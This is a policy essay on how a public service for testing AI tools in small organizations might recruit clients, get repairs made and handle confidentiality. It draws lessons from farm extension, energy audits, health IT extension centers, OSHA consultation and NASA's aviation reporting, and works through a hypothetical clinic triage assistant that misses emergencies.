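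Extension agents in poor countries often have far more farmers than they can visit. Many governments therefore rely on "contact farmers", who learn a method from the agent and are supposed to teach it to their neighbours. In *Seeing is believing*, Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu (2017) tested this arrangement in Mozambique with soil-conserving farming methods. Every village had contact farmers and the same extension network. In the treatment villages, the contact farmers also attended a three-day central training course, so they did not have to depend on what the local agent remembered or had time to explain.

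Contact farmers who took the course adopted the researchers' new methods much more often, but the methods still spread little to their neighbours. *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier report on the project by the food policy institute IFPRI, gives the more encouraging preliminary result that women adopted 10% more of the techniques where a village had a female contact farmer.

An AI service could easily make the same mistake in its own statistics. If it trains one official from each of fifty counties and records fifty counties as contacted, it is assuming that each official then teaches the county's benefits office, library and sheriff, and the Mozambique result is a reason to check that assumption.

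*Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019) reports an experiment in 168 villages in Malawi that varied who taught farmers two methods. One was a way of composting, and the other was "pit planting", in which farmers sow in small pits that hold water. About 12% of farmers had heard of pit planting beforehand, and 85% of those who did not use it gave lack of information as the main reason. In some villages the teacher was a government extension worker. In others it was a "lead farmer", who was educated and could afford to experiment, or a group of five "peer farmers", whom their neighbours regarded as average. The researchers offered some teachers in each category a reward that depended on results.

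Rewarding peer farmers increased adoption the most, according to *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which carried out the research. BenYishay and Mobarak think this is because farmers are most easily convinced by people whose conditions resemble their own. A peer's success is better evidence of what an ordinary farmer can achieve than a lead farmer's, which might be due to better land or more money. But peers have their own fields to tend, and little reason to spend time teaching without a reward. Similarly, a benefits clerk whose small county has just had its chatbot tested might persuade the next county better than a professor could, if somebody pays for the clerk's time.

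Mobile phones make contact cheap. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) reviewed studies of farm advice by phone in sub-Saharan Africa and India. On average, the advice raised yields by 4% and the odds of using a recommended input by 22%. The rise in odds meant a small increase in the share of farmers using the input, because initial adoption was only between 3% and 10%, according to slides by Kremer (2021). Odds are the share who adopt divided by the share who don't, so raising them by 22% takes adoption from 3% to about 3.6%, or from 10% to about 11.9%. That is between 6 and 19 more adopters for every 1,000 farmers who get the messages.

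*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) pooled six text-message programmes covering 128,000 farmers in East Africa. The messages raised the odds of following the recommended practices by a factor of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29), the same figure as in the 2019 review, which had much less data. That review drew partly on the same research programme, so the match is not independent confirmation. Repeating the messages increased their effect, but adding detail or wording them to exploit findings from psychology did not.

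Text messages are so cheap that even these small changes can justify sending them. A shared incident desk could text its warnings to every eligible organization, not only to clients, and should probably send them more than once. It should not expect most recipients to act, because a farmer can follow a message about lime by buying a bag, but a county told to "check your chatbot's income limits" still needs someone who knows how.

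### What factories did with free energy audits

The closest parallel for how organizations act on free expert advice comes from American manufacturing. Since 1976 the Department of Energy's Industrial Assessment Centers have sent teams of engineering students and professors into small and medium-sized factories to look for ways to save energy. The audit is free. To qualify, a plant must have fewer than 500 employees and no professional staff who could do the assessment, so the programme selects its clients much as an AI extension service would. The team writes a report recommending specific changes, then telephones six to nine months later to ask which of them the plant has carried out or will definitely carry out within a year.

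*Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) analysed nearly 39,000 recommendations made to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The plants adopted 53% of them. The average recommendation cost $7,400 to carry out and was expected to save $5,600 a year.

Clients varied widely around the average. Anderson and Newell had to leave 3,771 plants out of their statistical model because each had adopted either all of its energy recommendations or none. Of those plants, 48%, or about 1,800, had asked for an audit, received a report and adopted none of its recommendations. They made up one in five of the whole sample, and slightly more than one in five adopted everything. A service that reports only the share of recommendations adopted would not show how many of its visits led to no change.

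The *payback time* of a project is its cost divided by its yearly savings, so a $7,400 project that saves $5,600 a year pays for itself in about 16 months. Adoption fell as payback time rose, from about 70% of projects when the payback time was close to zero to about 30% when it was nine years. The typical plant seemed to accept projects only if they paid for themselves within a little over one year. For equipment that lasts ten years, that means requiring a return of roughly 80% a year, far more than the plant would pay to borrow the money.

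Cost also affected adoption more than savings did. A 10% increase in cost lowered the probability of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while a 10% increase in annual savings raised it by 0.6 points. Doubling the cost of a typical project without changing its savings would lower the probability by roughly six points. Budget rules may be part of the reason. Surveys cited by Anderson and Newell found that most of these firms consider $5,000 a large investment, and that projects above $10,000 often need approval under a separate capital budget.

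Plants turned down 30% of the projects that were expected to pay for themselves almost immediately, so money did not fully explain their decisions. The reasons they gave included a lack of staff to do the work and worries about disrupting equipment. Students may also have underestimated the costs, and managers who suspected this would have been right to hesitate.

These figures rely on what managers said over the telephone, and the database counts some projects as adopted when the plant completed only part of them. Anderson and Newell also cannot say how many projects the plants would have carried out without an audit, though comments in the database indicate that a small number were already on the way. The plants had asked for the visit, so they already had some interest in the subject. A service that persuaded reluctant clients to accept one would probably see an adoption rate below 53%.

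### The health IT Regional Extension Centers

In 2009, when few American doctors kept electronic records, Congress offered them money to start and paid for advisers to help. The advisers worked for 62 Regional Extension Centers, which the federal health department modelled explicitly on agricultural extension. The programme cost about $720 million and aimed to assist 100,000 doctors, nurse practitioners and other providers. It gave priority to small practices, community health centers and rural hospitals.

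Lynch, Kendall and colleagues report in *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program* that 133,922 primary care providers had enrolled by June 2013, 44% of all those in the country. The researchers worked for the federal office that ran the programme, but their records were unusually complete because the centers had to log each client's progress to get paid. They counted how many providers had a working electronic record system and how many had reached "meaningful use", a federal standard that required providers to do specified things with their records, such as prescribing electronically and checking for dangerous drug combinations.

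| Providers enrolled with a center, June 2013 | Number | Using electronic records | Meaningful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small primary care practices | 48,765 | 84% | 52% |
| Public hospital outpatient departments and other underserved settings | 38,029 | 86% | 45% |
| Groups of practices | 20,183 | 90% | 58% |
| Federally funded health centers | 16,911 | 92% | 38% |
| Rural clinics and small rural hospitals | 10,034 | 82% | 37% |
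| All | 133,922 | 86% | 48% |

About 21% of the nation's primary care providers (44% × 48%) had both enrolled and reached meaningful use within about three years. That is seven times the 3% in the invented AI example. Most of the difference comes from the rates of contact and acceptance, which the enrolment figure combines.

American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016), which the federal government commissioned, draws on 204 interviews at 17 centers. Center staff recruited doctors by phone, by fax and at conferences, but said the best way to reach them was through people the doctors already trusted, such as medical societies, respected local physicians and former clinic employees. Rural centers hired staff who lived in the area. After a practice enrolled, advisers typically contacted it at least every two weeks, and one described the method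 as "general pressure relentlessly applied".

Price also affected enrolment. About two-thirds of the centers charged nothing. Louisiana's center charged solo doctors $1,250 if they still used paper records and $500 if they already had electronic ones. Four of the 17 centers in the case studies dropped their fees after they had trouble signing up doctors. Centers that kept their fees argued that payment showed commitment. That may have been true of the clients who paid, but a fee also deters some practices that would have acted on free help.

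To estimate what the centers added, American Institutes for Research compared physicians who had enrolled with physicians who had not, matching them on characteristics such as practice type and county, then adjusting for remaining differences. Among physicians without an older system, 89% of participants had adopted electronic records, against 58% of non-participants. The shares receiving payments for meaningful use were 68% and 12%.

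If participants would otherwise have done as non-participants did, 58 of every 89 adopters would have bought a system anyway, so the help led to only about a third of the adoption. By the same reasoning, it led to more than four-fifths of the successes at meaningful use. This is plausible, since learning to meet a long list of federal requirements without help is much harder for a doctor than buying software.

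But the two groups may have differed in ways that no record captured. A doctor who intended to claim the payment had an obvious reason to enrol, unlike one who planned to retire in two years. The centers also had a reason to prefer promising clients, since much of their funding depended on how many providers reached each milestone. Both kinds of selection would make the centers look more effective than they were. The bias could also run the other way, because a confident doctor may have seen no need for an adviser.

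American Institutes for Research tried several ways to remove these biases. In one, it predicted enrolment from the number of teaching physicians and hospitals with medical school links in each county, assuming that these numbers affected adoption only through enrolment. Enrolment's association with adoption became larger but much less precise, and its association with payments became smaller but stayed strong. The assumption is debatable, because a county with a teaching hospital may also have more people who know how to install records software. About half of the physicians invited to take part did not answer, though further checks for that problem made little difference. Selection could explain a good part of the 56-point gap in payments, but probably not all of it.

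The payments were large, up to $44,000 per physician over five years from Medicare or $63,750 over six years from Medicaid. Non-participants could claim them too, so the payments alone cannot explain the gap between the groups. But the gap measures the value of advice to people who stood to earn tens of thousands of dollars by following it, which limits what can be inferred from it about other programmes. In states where Medicaid started its payments late, clinics told one center that they would love to go ahead but had no motive besides the payments.

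Enrolled physicians were also less likely than those who hadn't enrolled to say that electronic records helped them deliver better care. The American Institutes for Research suggests that some felt compelled to adopt them. A service can get clients to meet a standard without convincing them that it is worth meeting, and they may do less once nobody is checking.

When federal grants began to run out, 85% of the regional extension centers surveyed planned to stay open, according to Medical Economics' *Regional extension centers plan to stay open despite funding cuts* (2014). Health IT Caucus' *As funding ends Regional Extension Centers adjust business models* (2016) reported a federal estimate that 90% would do so. But American Institutes for Research found that only 22 centers, or 36%, had secured funds to support their services beyond the grant, some of it from state Medicaid agencies. The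 center for Minnesota and North Dakota closed after six years and work with nearly 5,100 clinicians, according to Health IT Answers' *Regional Extension Centers Closing*.

To survive, centers often changed their clients or purpose. Many planned to charge fees and to look for customers who could afford them, such as specialists and large medical groups, because neither their staff nor the doctors interviewed thought that most small practices would pay. Health Data Management's *Regional extension centers help providers prep for MACRA* describes others that began helping practices with MACRA, a law that changed how Medicare pays doctors. An organization can therefore outlive its grant while the clients it was set up to serve lose their free help.

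### Advice to one firm or to a group

In Colombia, researchers randomized which firms got help, which removes the selection problem for the firms in the trial. The government offered free management consulting to makers of car parts, through a public announcement and car manufacturers that knew the firms. Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020), in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, report that 218 firms applied. The organizers removed firms that were too small or only traded in parts, and some others dropped out, leaving 159. These included about 20% of all Colombian firms in the official category for car parts and 34% of those with 50 to 250 workers. Most of the smallest and largest firms did not take part.

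All 159 firms received a diagnosis of their management and a written plan for improvement. A third of them, chosen at random, got nothing more. Another third got 500 hours of individual consulting, costing about $29,000 per firm. The rest worked with consultants in groups of three to eight firms from the same region, for 408 hours and about $10,500 each. Because the control group also received a report, the trial measured what follow-up help adds to a report.

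Individual and group consulting improved firms' management practices by about the same amount. The consultants scored 141 practices, such as tracking performance and setting budgets. By 2015, firms in the control group used 56% of these practices, and both kinds of consulting raised that share by 8 to 10 percentage points. Relative to the control group, sales over the next three to four years rose by 28% to 33% at firms that received group consulting and by 5% to 13% at those that received individual consulting, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

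Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney (2026), in *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade*, followed the firms through government records for up to ten years. Firms that received group consulting had annual sales about 55% higher than the control group's and profits 48% higher. By September 2024, a quarter of the control firms had closed, and the survival rate of the group-consulting firms was 13 percentage points higher. The survival difference is fairly uncertain because each arm had only 53 firms. The estimated effects of individual consulting were about half as large as those of group consulting, but too imprecise to rule out either no effect or an equal one. The safest reading is that group consulting worked at least as well as individual consulting, at about a third of the cost.

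Firms in the same group tended to improve the same practices. Having a member that already excelled at a practice made no visible difference. Iacovone and colleagues take this as a sign that the firms experimented and learned together instead of copying the strongest member. A year later, 54% of the firms still talked to other members of their group at least occasionally.

The group format also seems to have helped weak firms most. Among firms that began with poor management, 92% of those in group consulting survived, compared with 56% of the control group. Such firms may be hard to recruit, because bad managers often don't know they are bad. On an international management scale from 1 to 5, Colombian manufacturers averaged 2.50 but rated themselves 3.76. American firms overrated themselves by much less, averaging 3.32 and rating themselves 3.57.

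Organizations can also drop good practices after adopting them. Iacovone and colleagues cite an Indian consulting experiment in which researchers returned after nine years and found that firms had dropped half of the practices they had adopted, often because the manager had left or the directors were too busy. Most services make their follow-up call a few months after a visit, when the share of clients acting on the advice may be at its highest.

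### Free cybersecurity scanning

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, offers public bodies and companies a scanning service that takes very little effort to use. A client signs a form and lists its internet addresses. CISA then scans those addresses for known weaknesses and emails regular reports.

CISA counted about 7,800 critical infrastructure organizations enrolled by August 2024. Its definition of critical infrastructure covers local government, hospitals, water utilities and much private industry, so very many organizations are eligible. Even if all of those enrolled had been state or local governments, they would have made up less than 9% of such governments. At most a fifth of such governments belonged to the MS-ISAC when its membership was free.

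CISA also warns organizations when it finds that one of their devices has a weakness that ransomware gangs are known to exploit. It sent 1,754 warnings in 2023. In 852 cases, or 49%, it later found that the owner had patched the device, protected it in some other way or taken it offline. Some owners would have done so without a warning. The other half left the device exposed despite the warning.

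That is close to the 53% for energy recommendations, but the similarity may be a coincidence. A software patch is usually free and saves no money directly, whereas an energy project costs thousands of dollars and earns them back. Neither figure includes organizations that never signed up or that nobody contacted.

### What AI testing can take from this

Nobody has measured these links for AI testing in small organizations, so conclusions drawn from farms, factories and doctors' offices are inferences.

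Organizations will probably be harder to persuade to make safety repairs than to save energy. A factory that fixes a leaking air compressor sees the benefit on its own electricity bill, whereas correcting a county's chatbot mostly benefits residents. Many such repairs would never pay for themselves, and plants carried out only about 30% of projects that took nine years to pay back. Counties may act more often than this comparison suggests, because officials want to avoid press coverage of families who were wrongly refused. Even so, a service would be optimistic to expect half of its recommendations to be adopted.

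Because upfront cost seems to matter so much, the service should reduce the client's share of the work. Replacing an old leaflet takes an hour, so the tester can help the benefits office do it before leaving. If the vendor has to change something, the tester can draft the request. If a repair needs a new contract or a budget decision, the tester should write a short case for whoever must approve it. The Colombian control group, which got a plan but no help carrying it out, is another reason to pay for this work and not only for more tests.

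A service that waits for applications will probably hear least from the organizations that need it most, because they have nobody to fill in the form and often nobody who suspects a problem. The Regional Extension Centers are evidence that a service can reach such organizations. They enrolled 52% of rural primary care providers, compared with 44% nationally, and at least one provider in 83% of federally funded health centers. But those health centers and the small rural hospitals then reached meaningful use less often than other clients. An AI service could pay its local partners more for each small or rural client, as long as part of the payment depends on repairs. It would also have to plan for more visits to those clients. Some will stay away because they fear that a regulator will see the results, and recruitment alone cannot fix that.

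Better publicity may not be enough either. J-PAL's *The Impact of Energy Efficiency Messaging on Audit Takeup and Investment* describes an experiment that tested whether information, persuasion and money would get 101,881 Wisconsin households to have an energy audit. Hunt Allcott and Michael Greenstone, who ran the experiment, found no evidence that lack of information or inattention was stopping people from having audits. Many households had presumably decided that an audit was not worth the trouble. A small charity might decide the same about an AI test, and it could be right if its chatbot only gives opening hours.

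Offering help to groups might make organizations more likely to accept it and act on it. Six counties that use the same chatbot could meet with one tester and work together to run the shared questions and press the vendor for repairs. A nervous official may find it easier to join five neighbours than to invite an expert alone. The Colombian firms benefited from group help even though they had different products, so counties with the same rules and vendor might do even better. However, results from auto parts firms may not apply to benefits advice.

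Purchasing rules could raise demand more than any of this. The health IT centers recruited so well partly because doctors earned money for following their advice and faced penalties later for ignoring the new standard. A state that helps counties buy chatbots could require a local test before it pays, and withhold the last instalment until a retest confirms the repairs. An insurer with enough claims data to know that testing reduces losses could offer a lower premium to clinics that test their tools, but few insurers can have much of that data yet for most AI products.

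Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold a basic cybersecurity certificate, Cyber Essentials, for certain contracts. Small firms that obtain the certificate can get some cyber insurance with it. A decade later, only about 3% of British businesses said in a government survey that they followed the scheme. Firms that don't want those contracts have little reason to follow it. Similarly, a condition on state money would reach most counties but few restaurants, because few restaurants receive state money.

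Compulsion also changes which organizations take part. Suppose a state adopts the funding condition, and the service in the first example now contacts 90% of eligible organizations, of which 70% accept. The new clients are less keen, so only 40% of those that accept act on the results. The number of improved organizations rises from 30 to 252, but the service must test 630 systems instead of 60. If each test takes one person two weeks, the service would need about 27 testers instead of three. If the state passed the rule without hiring them, counties would wait years for a test, or the testers would start writing quick reports that satisfied the rule but identified very few problems.

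## Confidentiality and the separation of advice from enforcement

A clinic that asks for a free test has to let outsiders record how its system fails. Before the test, its managers can truthfully say they know of no problem, but afterwards their files contain a dated list of failures and the prompts that reproduce them. If the testers work for a regulator, the list could lead to an investigation. A patient who later sues could demand it in court. If the client is a county or a public hospital, a journalist could request it under a public-records law. An insurer may ask about known defects before renewing a policy.

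A test report creates the most legal risk for a client that doesn't act on it. Negligence cases often depend on what the defendant knew or should have known. If testers tell a clinic in March that its software misses emergencies, the clinic does nothing, and a patient dies in May, the report will help the family prove that the clinic knew. Without a test, the family would have to argue that the clinic should have known, which is usually harder. A manager who doubts that the clinic can afford to fix its software therefore has a reason not to ask for a test, even if patients would be safer with one.

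A service can promise that its staff will keep information confidential, but that promise does not bind a court. In American healthcare, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets clinics send analyses of their errors to a federally listed patient safety organization, and courts generally cannot order the clinics to hand those analyses over. A testing service might be able to work through such an organization. However, the law does not protect original patient records, and it does not cover schools or county benefits offices.

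### OSHA's wall between consultants and inspectors

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. Since 1975 it has also funded free, confidential advice through its On-Site Consultation Program. State agencies and universities employ the consultants, and the federal government reimburses 90% of the cost. According to OSHA's *Consultation Agreements* (1984), the program uses state staff because federal staff could not advise an employer on site without triggering citations for the violations they saw.

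The programme served an average of 22,970 private workplaces a year between 2012 and 2022, excluding three unusual years (OSHA, 2023). More than half had 25 or fewer employees. Consultants found about 101,000 serious or imminent hazards a year, more than four per workplace. OSHA's *On-Site Consultation Program* gives a current figure of about 20,000 visits a year.

Consultants come only when an employer asks, and small firms in hazardous industries have priority. The employer can limit the visit to one machine or process but must let the consultant talk to workers, and any hazard the consultant notices elsewhere is covered too. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 1908 Consultation Agreements* (2024), the employer's duties depend on how serious the hazard is.

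| What the consultant finds | What the employer must do | If the employer does not correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Protect workers immediately | The consultant tells the workers and OSHA's enforcement staff at once |
| Serious hazard | Post it where workers can read it, and correct it by an agreed date | The consultation manager notifies enforcement staff, who decide whether to act |
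| Lesser hazard | Let workers see the finding | No referral |

Oklahoma's consultants give an employer 10 to 30 days to correct serious hazards that it cannot remove during the visit, according to the state's *Consultation Tips*. The employer can get an extension if it has tried in good faith to meet the deadline, the delay is beyond its control, and it is protecting workers in the meantime.

Apart from these referrals, inspectors rarely learn who asked for help. The consultants have their own managers, and under OSHA's *Relationship to enforcement* they may not pass clients' names or files to inspectors except in a few cases, such as to postpone an inspection. A consultant's visit in progress normally takes priority over a routine inspection, but not over one prompted by a death, a complaint or an imminent danger. But an inspector who comes later can still cite a hazard the consultant missed.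 OSHA can also obtain the consultant's report if it has independent reason to believe that the employer left a serious hazard uncorrected, created it again or lied to the programme. An employer that volunteers the report may get a lower penalty.

In 1999 OSHA proposed a weaker separation, under which enforcement staff could get consultants' reports on request. Many employers replied that they would not use the consultants without a guarantee of confidentiality, and OSHA settled for the narrower conditions above, as its *Consultation Agreements* (2000) recounts. It still required a posted list of hazards to inform workers. Employers objected that lawyers, competitors and disgruntled employees could use the list against them, so OSHA limited it to serious hazards, left out the recommended repairs, and required a statement that the list is not a citation.

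Participation does not seem to have suffered under the posting rule. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2001), a review by Congress's audit office, counts 26,418 visits in fiscal year 2000, just before the rule took effect. OSHA reported 28,998 consultations in 2003. The first figure omits several states, so the programme may not have grown, but a large drop would probably have been visible.

GAO also interviewed employers, trade associations and worker representatives about why firms do or don't take part. The two main deterrents were the cost of repairs and doubts about the consultants' competence. Fear of leaks may have ranked lower because the programme was already confidential. The two main attractions were a safer workplace and preparation for an OSHA inspection.

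OSHA used to write to workplaces with high injury rates, warning that it might inspect them and suggesting several sources of help, including a free consultation. Abt Associates' *The Effect of High-Rate Letters on OSC Requests* (2015) measured the response. Among workplaces with fewer than 250 employees, 10.6% of those that got a letter asked for a consultation within a year, compared with 8.8% of a control group. The possibility of inspection gives employers a reason to call the consultants, but inspectors can also act if the consultants refer an employer to them.

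An AI service would start with less of this support, since no agency routinely inspects the chatbots of clinics and counties. Several agencies have some authority over them through laws on privacy, civil rights, medical devices or consumer protection, but none would have to honour another's promise. OSHA's arrangement is simpler because its consultants mainly have to keep their findings from OSHA's own enforcement staff. Some state AI offices have a further problem because they both advise other agencies and enforce the rules. They could separate these roles as OSHA did, by paying a university or a separate agency to do the testing.

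### Whether consultation prevents injuries

GAO complained in 2001 that OSHA could not tell whether injuries fell after a consultation. In 2023, OSHA acknowledged that nobody had yet empirically studied the programme's effect on injuries. OSHA estimates that the visits prevent 8,791 injuries a year, with benefits of $1.48 billion, but both figures depend on an assumed effect. It took the 35,162 injuries it would expect among the workers covered and assumed that visits prevent 25% of them, as a new safety programme might.

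Washington State runs a legally separate consultation programme and has studied it for two decades. Foley (2025), in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023*, compares changes in the rate of compensable injury claims (broadly, those serious enough to keep someone off work) from the year of a visit to the following year. The study separates fixed sites, such as factories, from a group that includes construction and transport firms.

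| Average change in claims rate, 2019–2023 | Fixed sites | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| No visit | −1.2% | −3.1% |
| Inspection | −21.8% | −6.8% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | +13.8% |

At fixed sites, advice looks about as good as enforcement. But firms choose whether to have a consultation, and those that ask for one may have been about to improve anyway. Foley adjusts for firms' size and past claims but cannot adjust for their intentions. The consultation group is also small, with 101 firms in the latest year, and the result for other firms changes a lot from year to year.

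The smallest firms are the most like an AI service's clients, and the evidence for them is discouraging. *DOSH Compliance and Consultation Visits and Compensable Claims Rates in Washington State* (Foley, 2020) found that claims at fixed sites with fewer than 25 workers rose by 10.1% after a consultation, though the increase was not statistically significant. OSHA's programme therefore provides good evidence that small employers will accept confidential advice with conditions attached, but much weaker evidence that the advice prevents harm.

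### A third party for pilots' mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so a pilot who drifts into the wrong airspace has a reason to keep quiet about it. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Staff at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System read each report and may call the reporter for details. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter and publish the lessons in safety alerts, a newsletter and a searchable database.

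According to FAA guidance, NASA screens reports for crimes and accidents and passes those to the authorities with the names still attached. NASA tells people not to send such reports. For other reports, FAA rules forbid the FAA to use the report itself in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but will waive the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, which explains the scheme to drone operators, adds that the person must have sent NASA the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

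A state university could take NASA's role for reports of AI near misses, such as the wrong dose the nurse found in an instruction sheet. Removing names would protect her from her employer as well as a regulator. It would also help a vendor's employee who knew of a fault but could not get anyone to fix it.

But like red-teaming, the reports could reveal a hazard without showing how common it is. The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report, and NASA can observe only the result. If reports about wrong doses rise from 40 to 80 in a year, the tools may have become twice as dangerous, nurses may have become twice as willing to report, or more clinics may have bought the tools. The penalty waiver also skews the count, because it gives people more reason to report events for which they might be punished. FAA's *Business Rules* states that fewer than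 20% of reports enter the database, so a count from the database would miss most of them. And once NASA has removed the names, an outside researcher cannot go back to ask whether anyone fixed the problem.

### Protection from fines in the EU

The European Union takes a different approach in its AI Act's regulatory sandboxes. Under Article 57, authorities may not fine a company for infringing the act if it keeps to its sandbox's agreed plan and terms and follows the supervising authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave guidance. The company remains liable for any harm to third parties, and the authority can suspend a test that reveals a significant risk nobody can effectively reduce.

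The regulator in a sandbox sees a company's failures and agrees in advance not to fine it for them. This arrangement suits a vendor that is unsure how the law applies to its product. It offers much less to a clinic, which is usually a deployer rather than a provider, and would offer nothing to a clinic that worries mainly about lawsuits.

Most of these sandboxes may not open for months. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, legislators had rushed it through so that it would precede 2 August, when the act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. VdA, a law firm, lists the new dates:

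| Requirement | New date |
|---|---|
| Each member state must have a sandbox | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

If a country waits until the last day to open its sandbox, vendors there will have four months to use it before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. The amendment also allows the European Commission's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office oversight*.

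### The case against secrecy

Confidentiality protects the client, while patients and residents bear most of the harm. Workers at an OSHA client can at least read about serious hazards on the noticeboard. A patient who types "chest pain" into a clinic's website gets no such notice and never agreed that the test results would be confidential. If they had known the results, they might have called an ambulance instead.

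Secrecy also does more harm in AI than in workplace safety. A missing saw guard endangers people in one factory, but a fault in a chatbot probably exists wherever the same version runs. An AI service that copied OSHA's rules exactly would therefore hide more danger than OSHA does.

Clients may also ignore the advice they receive, as about one in five factories did after their energy audits. Those factories only wasted some electricity, but a clinic that ignored advice could leave patients in danger while a publicly funded service knew about it and said nothing.

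These are strong objections, but publication can reveal only the faults that somebody has found. Suppose 100 clinics with serious faults would accept a completely secret test, and 50 of them would then fix the faults. If deadlines and the threat of referral raised that share to 85% but deterred some clinics from applying, more clinics would still make repairs as long as at least 59 applied (59 × 0.85 ≈ 50.2). Publishing clients' names might raise the share to 95%, but if only 30 clinics applied, fewer than 29 would make repairs.

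All these figures are invented. OSHA's experience suggests that deadlines and referral do not drive most small employers away, but it provides no comparable evidence on the effect of publishing their names. The calculation also treats all clinics alike, although those that expect the worst results have the most reason to stay away.

### Rules between secrecy and publication

Deadlines for serious hazards have the longest record of the possible compromises. They would be harder to apply to AI because OSHA's consultants can look up most hazards in published standards, while AI testers often have no standard to consult. The service should therefore define a serious fault before its first visit. One workable definition is a fault that could recur in normal use and could plausibly cause injury, the loss of a benefit or a home, or the exposure of private records. Clients also need a way to dispute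 a finding or a deadline. An OSHA client has 15 working days after receiving the report to ask for a discussion with the consultation manager.

The service could also publish anonymized findings, as NASA does. Removing the name will not always hide the client. If only two counties in a state have a benefits chatbot in Vietnamese, a finding about one embarrasses both. The service could wait until at least five clients fit the description, or combine its findings with findings from other states. Other organizations would learn what to test for from the anonymized findings, but residents still could not tell whether their county had the problem.

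A duty to warn other users of the same product would do more to protect the public. As with the incident desk's warnings, the service would name the product but not the client. The client and the vendor should both agree to such warnings before testing begins, because the vendor may be able to guess the client from the prompts and some contracts forbid customers to publish test results. If a vendor refuses, the service can decline to test the product and tell other clients why. In fairness to the vendor, the service should reproduce the fault without the client's documents before it blames the product, unless a delay could lead to deaths.

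The service should not give out logos or certificates. OSHA recognises employers through its Safety and Health Achievement Recognition Program, which has more than 1,000 sites. An employer qualifies by accepting a full visit, correcting every hazard found and running an exemplary safety programme, and in return it is exempt from routine inspections for at least a year. This is defensible for a factory whose machines seldom change, but an AI vendor can update its model the week after a test. Awarding logos while keeping reports confidential would also mean that the public saw only favourable results. A client should be free to publish its whole report, but not selected sentences, and the service should be free to correct false claims publicly.

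### A triage assistant that misses emergencies

A hypothetical clinic lets patients describe their symptoms on its website, where an AI triage assistant tells each patient to call an ambulance, come in the same day or book a routine appointment. The clinic's signed agreement with the extension service contains the rules above and names the state health department as the recipient of any referral.

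With a doctor's help, the testers write 200 emergency cases in the words patients might use. The assistant sends 24 of them to a same-day or routine appointment. That is a miss rate of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%. About 1,500 patients use the assistant each month, and perhaps 30 of them have an emergency. If the test cases resemble real ones, the assistant misses three or four emergencies a month.

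The clinic's director wants to keep the assistant anyway. Before the clinic had it, one caller in ten hung up before reaching a nurse, and the nurses missed about 4% of the emergencies they heard. If people with emergencies hung up as often as everyone else, the old arrangement failed 10% + (90% × 4%) = 13.6% of them, so switching the assistant off might not save anyone. However, callers who hang up know that nobody has assessed them and may go to a hospital, whereas patients the assistant directs to a routine appointment have a reason to stay at home.

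The testers then notice that 20 of the 24 failures mention at least one of ten warning signs, such as chest pain or trouble breathing. A simple filter could send anyone who mentions one of these signs straight to a nurse, which would leave four misses in 200, or 2%. But the testers designed the filter around these failures, so it will probably do worse on new ones, and they need to write another 200 cases to check it. If the assistant and filter together miss none of those, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate will be about 1.5%, or roughly one missed emergency every two months.

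Under OSHA's definition this would count as an imminent danger, since a patient could die before an ordinary deadline. The service therefore asks for protection the same day. The clinic can switch off the assistant, or add the filter and have a nurse read every message until the second test is complete. Reading about 50 messages a day at a minute each takes less than an hour, but the clinic would have to switch off the assistant at night if no nurse is on duty. The clinic gets 30 days to arrange a lasting repair, with an extension if the vendor is late and the temporary protection is working. It must also check past conversations for patients who got the wrong advice.

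The service warns the vendor and the product's other users that day, whatever the director decides. If the director rejects every form of protection, the service notifies the health department and tells the clinic's staff. OSHA's consultants would also warn the people in danger, but the service cannot reach patients who have not yet used the website, so the agreement should allow it to name the clinic publicly only in this situation.

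The referral may be the weakest part of the plan. OSHA's enforcement staff have clear authority over workplace hazards, while a health department may have no power over a clinic's software and no staff who understand the test. The service needs to settle both issues with the department before it accepts its first clinic. Otherwise the director could ignore the referral, and the assistant would go on missing three or four emergencies a month.

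## Capture by funders, vendors and larger clients

A public service is *captured* when it favors the interests of its funders, suppliers or most powerful clients. This can happen without corruption, even in an extension service that tests carefully and keeps its clients' secrets. If a hospital group's fees pay a tester's salary, the tester will probably answer that group's emails first. If one AI company supplies the testing software for free, the service's director may hesitate to publish that company's failures. And if the staff help whoever calls, they will spend most of their time with organizations that have someone available to call.

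Capture is hard to see from outside, because a captured service can be busy, competent and popular with its clients. Satisfaction surveys miss the problem because the organizations the service neglects don't fill them in. American agricultural extension has the longest record of capture.

### Farm bureaus and county agents

The first "farm bureau" was part of the chamber of commerce in Broome County, New York, which set it up in 1911 to organize field demonstrations, according to Living History Farm's *Ag Lobbies Washington*. Similar groups spread along with the county agents, partly because many states would not send an agent until a county's farmers had organized and promised money for the work. The county bureaus then formed state federations and a national one, which opened a permanent lobby in Washington.

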